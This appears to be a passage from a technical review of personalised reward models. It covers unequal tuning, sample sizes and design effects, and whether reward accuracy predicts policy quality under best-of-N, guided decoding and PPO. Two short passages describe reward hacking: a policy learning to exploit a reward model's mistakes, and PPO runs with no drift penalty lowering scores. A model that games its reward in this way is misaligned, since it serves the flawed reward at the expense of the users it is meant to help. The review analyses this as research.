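| Study | Settings tried for personalised models | Settings tried for the single model | Training data | Weights trained | Repeats and reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues (language tasks) | No search described; KL weight differs by dataset | No search described | Same labels; VPL sees each with several sets of context labels | Small adapters in the language model, plus VPL's encoder | 3 seeds for GPT-2, 1 for Llama 2; standard deviations |
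| Kim and Kim | SPL: 3 KL weights, 4 penalty weights, 4 values of $\eta$, 3 depths; VPL: 3 KL weights | No search described | 55,636 samples with two types, 111,272 with four | SPL needs 3% to 6% more memory than VPL | 3 seeds; standard deviations |
| Ryan and colleagues | GPO: up to 54 combinations; VPL: 3 at 8B; PAL: 2 | 1 | Far more for the single model | Adapters for VPL and the single model; PAL's language model frozen | 95% intervals from resampling the test data |
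| Lee and colleagues | VRF: up to 240 combinations; others: "original protocols" | "Original protocols" | Same labels, including context labels of seen users | The whole 0.6B language model for VRF | 5 seeds with new data splits; standard deviations |

Lee and colleagues ran the most lopsided search. For VRF, they tried three learning rates, two dropout rates, two strengths of weight decay, five numbers of base reward functions and two values for each of two other settings, a total of 240 combinations, and picked the best for each dataset. They tuned the baselines by the protocols of the original papers, which had used other language models and often other data. A single reward model has only the first three of these settings, so a matching search for it would have covered twelve combinations and taken little compute.

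A large search can raise a score by finding settings that really are better, an improvement the baseline might have shared, or by picking out a lucky result. If 240 settings were equally good and each measured accuracy had an independent error of half a point, the best would appear about 1.4 points better than the average. In a real search the effect would be smaller, because the settings share the same test questions and their errors are not independent. Choosing the settings on separate labels would remove this effect from the final score, but Lee and colleagues don't say which labels they used.

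VRF's gains on real annotators are only about two points, and ordinary training choices can change accuracy by a similar amount. When the same team trained VRF on PRISM with small adapters instead of updating the whole language model, its accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about half its gain over the single model. VRF may also have been under-tuned, because the learning rate chosen on both TL;DR and PRISM was the highest of the three tried, and a higher one might have worked better.

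Lee and colleagues tested VRF with one part removed at a time, but they don't report repeating the search after each removal. If the settings suit only the complete model, some of the drop in accuracy comes from the settings rather than from the missing part.

On PersonalRewardBench, by contrast, the single model had the advantage in data but not in tuning. Ryan and colleagues trained it with one fixed recipe, which used a single pass through the data, a learning rate of 0.00001 and adapters in the language model's attention layers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, these adapters contain about 27 million weights. PAL's two-layer network had a similar number, around 34 million if its hidden layer was as wide as its input. So the number of trainable weights doesn't explain the single model's lead. Their location might, because the adapters change how the language model processes a response,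 while PAL's network only transforms the language model's final representation of it.

Tuning VPL, PAL and GPO may have achieved little on Chatbot Arena, where Ryan and colleagues had 19 users for choosing settings. If those users had as many pairs per person as the test set, they would supply only about 60 comparisons, and the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about six points. A choice between settings that differ by two or three points would be close to random.

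Ryan and colleagues also trained VPL at a learning rate chosen for a different kind of problem. They took the rate, 0.0003, from the original paper, where Poddar and colleagues list it for small networks in simulated robot tasks. For language models, Poddar and colleagues used 0.0001, as did Kim and Kim in their rerun. A rate three times too high could easily make training unstable or cause overfitting, and might explain why VPL did not improve with a larger language model on this benchmark. Ryan and colleagues also kept PAL at two prototypes on both datasets, although nobody knows how many groups with distinct tastes either dataset's users form.

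Unequal tuning could also explain why LoRe's large gain on PRISM disappeared when two other teams ran it. Those teams may have undertuned LoRe, or its designers may have undertuned the single reward model. A fair comparison would give each model the same number of tuning trials, choose settings using annotators who aren't in the test set, and report how accuracy rises with the number of trials.

### How many comparisons a two-point gain needs

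Even with perfect tuning, a small gain needs a large test. Suppose the single model's true accuracy is 60% and the personalised model's is 62%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% significance level. If each model had its own test set, each set would need

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.60\times0.40+0.62\times0.38\big)}{0.02^2}\approx 9{,}300$$

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

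Testing both models on the same comparisons is more efficient, because pairs on which both are right or both are wrong reveal nothing about which is better. Write $q$ for the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right. The number needed is then about $7.85\,q/0.02^2$:

| Pairs on which exactly one model is right | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 30% | 5,900 |

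Researchers can calculate $q$ from results they already have, but they seldom report it. Two models built on the same language model probably have a low $q$. A reasoning model and an ordinary reward model probably differ more often, so comparing them requires more data.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but labels from one annotator aren't, because they all reflect that person's tastes and topics. Some datasets also use the same response in several comparisons. If a PRISM user rates four responses and a researcher turns the ratings into six pairs, each response appears in three of them, so one surprising rating can produce three errors.

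Personalised models add another link between an annotator's labels, because they infer one hidden vector or one set of weights from the context labels and use it for every test pair from that person. A misleading context label can therefore make many predictions worse at once.

Survey statisticians handle this problem with the design effect. If each annotator supplies $m$ test comparisons and the correlation between results from the same annotator is $\rho$, the data are worth as much as

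$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent comparisons. Here a "result" is the difference between the two models on one pair: +1 if only the personalised model is right, −1 if only the single model is, and 0 otherwise.

This changes which of the datasets used by Lee and colleagues is more informative. For unseen annotators, TL;DR has about 22,900 test comparisons from 20 people, an average of 1,146 each. PRISM has 5,700 from 623 people, or about nine each. If the correlation within each annotator's comparisons is 0.02, the TL;DR test is equivalent to about 960 independent comparisons and the PRISM test to about 4,900. At that correlation, more labels from the same 20 people could never raise the TL;DR figure above 1,000, the number of people divided by the correlation. The true correlation is unknown, but PRISM's test is more informative if it is above about 0.003.

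Researchers can allow for the correlation by resampling whole annotators, instead of single comparisons, when they calculate an interval. Running more seeds doesn't solve the problem, because if every run uses the same test data, the spread between runs reflects only the randomness of training. In Kim and Kim's experiment with two types of user, SPL's 1.1-point gain was well above the variation in its accuracy between seeds, which was about 0.2 points. But if exactly one of the two models was right on 20% of the 6,042 test samples, the margin of error from the test data alone would be about 1.1 points, as large as the gain. With four types and 12,084 samples, the same assumption gives a margin of about 0.8 points, well below the 4.8-point gain.

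The same calculation gives the smallest gain that a given test can reliably detect. With $q$ at 30%, the 284 Chatbot Arena comparisons in PersonalRewardBench can detect a difference of about nine points. That is enough to detect the single model's lead of 12 or 13 points over VPL and PAL, but the test would probably miss a five-point gain from a personalised model over the single model.

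## Whether higher reward accuracy gives better policies

A more accurate reward model helps users only if it changes the responses they get from the policy. Researchers have measured this effect much less often than accuracy. Most of the policy comparisons use constructed users or a language model as the judge, and the main study with real people did not include a single-reward-model baseline.

### Three ways to use a reward

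Best-of-N selection leaves the policy alone and picks one of its finished responses. Guided decoding uses the reward while the policy is still writing. At each step, the decoder takes the policy's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and adds the token $v$ with the highest

$$\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,r(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-reward responses become more likely. To personalise it, developers need either a separate policy for each user or one policy that also receives information about the user, such as VPL's hidden vector.

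Pairwise accuracy does not directly measure several properties that affect how well a reward model works in use. Best-of-N works well if the top-scoring response is good, however the model ranks the rest. Guided decoding needs sensible scores for unfinished text. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as on which response scores higher.

### Different rankings, same response

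Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the user would rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. Three reward models rank them as follows.

| Reward model | Ranking | Pairs in the right order | Response the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 (100%) | A |
| Second | A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 (50%) | A |
| Third | B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 (83%) | B |

The first two models differ by 50 points in accuracy, yet the user gets the same response from both. The third is much more accurate than the second but picks a worse response. Only three of the six pairs include A, and a model that orders those three correctly always picks A. With eight responses, the best one appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, so a model could be 25% accurate and still pick the best response.

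Real errors are rarely so lopsided. If a model's errors are random, accuracy and best-of-N quality rise together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the model's rewards and the user's own valuations of the policy's responses. If both follow bell curves, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\rho,\qquad \text{best-of-8 gain}=1.42\,\rho$$

The gain is how far the chosen response lies above the policy's average response, in standard deviations of the user's valuations. A reward model with 60% accuracy gives a gain of 0.44, and one with 62% accuracy gives a gain of 0.52. The response chosen by the more accurate model would win about 52% of comparisons with the response chosen by the other model. So a two-point lead in accuracy, about what the best factorization models achieve on real annotators, should improve the policy slightly. Reliably detecting a 52% win rate would take about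 4,900 independent comparisons.

### How the gain can disappear

That estimate assumes that the reward model is as accurate on the policy's responses as on the test pairs, but the test pairs are often easier. Lee's team, for example, test only on best-against-worst pairs from PRISM, whose responses came from different language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that responses from a single policy tend to be more alike. Such responses may therefore differ little in the qualities that users disagree about.

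Reinforcement learning also depends on the scale of the rewards, which accuracy does not measure. The policy that maximises the usual objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is again the strength of the drift penalty. If the starting model writes two responses equally often and $\beta=0.5$, a reward model that scores the preferred response one unit higher gives a policy that picks it over the other 88% of the time. A reward model that scores it only 0.1 higher gives a policy that picks it 55% of the time, even though both reward models rank the pair correctly.

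A policy optimised strongly against a reward model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Cai and colleagues warn that this may be worse for personalised rewards, because they depend on limited and possibly narrow feedback from each user. A policy could learn to produce whatever a few context labels happened to favour.

Evidence on ordinary reward models is mixed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models after RLHF. But *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of general response quality, compared 113 reward models and found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted their performance in best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language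 models. A strong correlation across 113 models of very different quality doesn't mean that accuracy can show which of two models is better when their scores differ by only two points.

### Guided decoding with personalised rewards

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy predicts performance for personalised reward models. They chose guided decoding because they consider training a policy for every user too expensive and generating many responses to each prompt too slow.

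Their first measure, policy accuracy, applies the guided-decoding score to held-out pairs. For each response, they add up the policy's log probabilities and the weighted rewards over all tokens, then check whether the chosen response has the higher total. The policy generates no text in this test, so the measure only shows whether the guided policy ranks existing responses correctly.

The table gives results for unseen users on TL;DR. The team describe the preferences in this version as simple and binary, which suggests that a rule generated the labels.

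| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M policy | Policy accuracy, 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Single reward model | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| Policy without a reward | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

Only LoRe improved on the unguided policy. The separate networks ranked responses three points more accurately than the single reward model, but were five to nine points worse at guiding the policy. The unguided policy has a small advantage because its score is averaged over tokens, while the guided scores are totals, which tend to favour shorter responses.

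Across all methods, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy (Kendall's τ) was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of methods that rank in the same order on both measures, minus the share that rank in opposite orders. At 0.08, the method with the more accurate reward also has the more accurate policy in only 54% of pairs, and at 0.31 in about 66%.

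These correlations are imprecise because only eight methods in the underlying table have both scores. For two unrelated rankings of eight methods, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the results are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. To save compute, Rezk and colleagues measured policy accuracy there on one pair from each of 139 users. They emphasise that VPL had the highest policy accuracy even though its reward accuracy on these pairs was 9.5 points below the single model's. But VPL beat the single model at only two of the four policy sizes, each time by less than two points, and the standard error of each score is about four points.

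The team's reward accuracies on all PRISM pairs from unseen users are more reliable. The single reward model scored 64.5%, PReF 62.7%, PAL 62.5%, VPL 60.3% and LoRe 56.5%. The team also reports that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its PRISM results because of a data preparation problem. That may be why LoRe's 8.5-point gain disappeared in later studies.

### Comparing the output with users' own writing

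For a more direct test, the same team built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark with text that the users wrote themselves. Each user is a researcher, each prompt is the abstract of one of their papers, and the ideal response is that paper's title. In each preference pair, the chosen response is the real title and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. The team trained the reward models on data from 485 researchers and tested them on 126 others, with about 49 pairs per person.

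The policy then generates a title for each abstract. The main score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward or examples | – | 45.5 |
| Single reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe with alternating training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
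| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random examples from the user | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant examples from the user | – | 48.9 |

The single reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the policies trained with each wrote titles equally close to the real ones. LoRe with alternating training was as accurate as the single model, but its policies wrote worse titles on average, although the results varied widely between runs. Across methods, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every policy size, from −0.11 to −0.15.

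The scores may be nearly identical because the guidance was weak. The team chose $\lambda$ separately for each reward model, partly to keep the text fluent. If the chosen value is small, the policy writes much the same title whichever reward model guides it.

Pref-LaMP's preference pairs also leave little room for personalisation. The rejected title belongs to another paper, so a model can often reject it because it doesn't fit the abstract, without any information about the author's style. That explains how a single model reaches 85% accuracy. The benchmark clearly shows that a large difference in pairwise accuracy need not affect the output, but it is a weaker test of whether learning a person's tastes would improve the output.

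The last two rows of the table come from in-context learning, in which the policy reads some of the user's past choices in its prompt and no reward model is involved. Whether this works better than guidance depends on the size of the policy:

| Policy size | No reward or examples | Single reward model | Best personalised reward model | Most relevant examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
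| 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The best personalised reward model never beat the single one by more than 0.03 ROUGE points before rounding. In-context examples did worse than guidance with the two smaller policies, but beat it by 1.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter policy and by 2.9 with the 7-billion-parameter one. The prompts held eight examples, and adding more improved the scores.

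Rezk and colleagues therefore recommend in-context examples over personalised reward models for policies of 3 billion parameters or more. Their result doesn't show how much of the lead comes from personalisation, because a policy also learns from the examples what academic titles in the field look like. Titles by other authors on similar topics might work nearly as well, but the study doesn't include that control.

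### Six reward models and their policies

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a benchmark's ranking of reward models predicts the ranking of the policies they produce. It uses questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that lists what each user wants an answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that meets these criteria and one that avoids them.

The researchers then used six reward models to steer a half-billion-parameter policy, first with best-of-16 selection and then with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored the policy's answers against each user's criteria. The table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the reward models' accuracy on each benchmark and the quality of the resulting policies. The first two rows use the filtered datasets from Ryan and colleagues.

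| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Six reward models are too few to support the paper's conclusion that its own benchmark faithfully predicts policy quality. When two rankings of six models are unrelated, ρ has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking can change ρ by up to 0.29, which is more than the difference between PRISM and the new benchmark in either column. The paper's narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from comparing so few models.

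The individual scores are more informative. Accuracy is the average over the benchmark's three subject areas, and the policy scores range from 0 to 1.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
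| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best policy with both best-of-16 and PPO, but the least accurate one came a close second. Without any reward model, the policy scored 0.136. Best-of-16 raised this score with all six reward models, whereas PPO lowered it with two. The researchers had set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, which made reward hacking easier.

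All six are single reward models, and none received any information about the user. The experiment therefore shows how well accuracy predicts policy quality among single models, not whether personalisation improves a policy. The researchers also fine-tuned some personalised reward models but measured only their accuracy. When both models received a profile of the user, VPL was about 5 points more accurate than a single model with an 8-billion-parameter language model, but about 12 points less accurate with a 3-billion-parameter one.

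### A test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues learned PReF's base functions from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a taste for concise or formal answers. They then asked 28 volunteers to judge PReF's output. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT.

Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons to learn the person's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary response and the other was a personalised revision of it. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the response with various combinations of traits, then selected the version that best matched the volunteer's learned preferences. The volunteers did not know that the second half was a test.

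The personalised answer won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 comparisons were independent, so it probably allows for differences between people. Those differences were large in a breakdown for 25 participants, where some chose the personalised answer almost every time and others were close to indifferent.

This is good evidence that people liked the revised answers, but they were compared with a generic response, not one chosen by a single reward model. If most of the volunteers liked engaging answers, a single model could have picked an engaging revision for everybody and also won more than half the comparisons. Isolating the value of personalisation would require each volunteer to compare the revision chosen for them with the one a single reward model picks from the same set.

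### When a model grades the policy

Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers often use a model to judge a policy. The least informative judge is the reward model that guided the policy. Rezk and colleagues use Pref-LaMP to show how misleading this can be. For each reward model, the table compares how often it scored the title generated with its guidance above the unguided one with the change in ROUGE-1, both at 7 billion parameters. GenARM is a single reward model designed to score text token by token.

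| Guiding reward model | Win rate by its own scores | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 99.9% | +0.5 |
| GenARM | 99.8% | −0.3 |
| LoRe with alternating training | 96.3% | −4.4 |
| LoRe | 73.7% | +0.5 |
| VPL | 48.4% | −7.9 |

GenARM improved almost every title according to its own reward scores, but the titles became slightly less similar to the real ones. The single model and LoRe produced equally good titles, even though their win rates differed by 26 points. A win rate computed with the same reward that guided the policy shows only that guidance raised that reward. If the reward is wrong about the user's preferences, the same error affects both the policy and its grade.

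A separate language model can judge the responses from a description of the user, which avoids this problem. Lee's team used such a judge and found that best-of-8 selection with VRF won more often than selection with the other personalised models on unseen PRISM users. The judge can tell whether a response fits the description, but the description may leave out much of what the person cares about. In *PRISM-X*, for instance, GPT-4o predicted individual participants' choices poorly.

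An unreliable judge usually makes a real gain look smaller. Suppose users would prefer the personalised response 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with the user on 65% of comparisons, whichever response the user prefers. The measured win rate is then

$$0.60\times0.65+0.40\times0.35=53\%$$

A judge can also exaggerate the gain. If a user's profile lists creativity as a preference, the judge may score any creative-sounding response higher, even when the user would have wanted a plain answer to that question. The risk is greater when the training labels also came from a language model given the same profiles, because the reward model can then learn the judge's biases instead of the user's preferences.

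*Personalized RewardBench* reports that its judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. Those pairs were easy to tell apart because one answer was written to meet the user's criteria and the other to avoid them. The policies' answers, which mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.35, may be much harder to compare.

If GPT-4o's choices define what a simulated user wants, GPT-4o is the correct judge for that user and can measure exactly how well a policy satisfies them, but it can't measure whether a real person resembles them.

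### Large policy gains on constructed tasks

Supporters of personalised rewards can reply that more accurate rewards do give better policies when users want clearly different things. Their best example is VPL's simulated robots, because the researchers measured success by whether the robot achieved the user's goal rather than by the learned reward or a language model's judgement.

Gains on constructed users also appear in text tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a single reward model on simulated users, measuring each policy's win rate against responses from the initial model. PReF's win rate was more than 25 points higher on users defined by two style traits, and about 10 points higher on users GPT-4o simulated from PRISM profiles. In the TL;DR experiment by Rezk and colleagues, LoRe beat the single model by 9 points in reward accuracy and by more than 20 in policy accuracy.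 But MaxMin gained less than five points over a single reward model trained on balanced data.

Personalised rewards can therefore improve policies a great deal when users differ widely and the reward model has learned those differences. Accuracy gains are much smaller with real annotators, and none of these studies had real people choose between a response selected by a personalised reward model and one selected by a single reward model. Such a test would be simple to design, since both models could pick from the same candidates. But if the accuracy gain is only two points, the test would need thousands of comparisons, over ten times as many as the PReF study collected.
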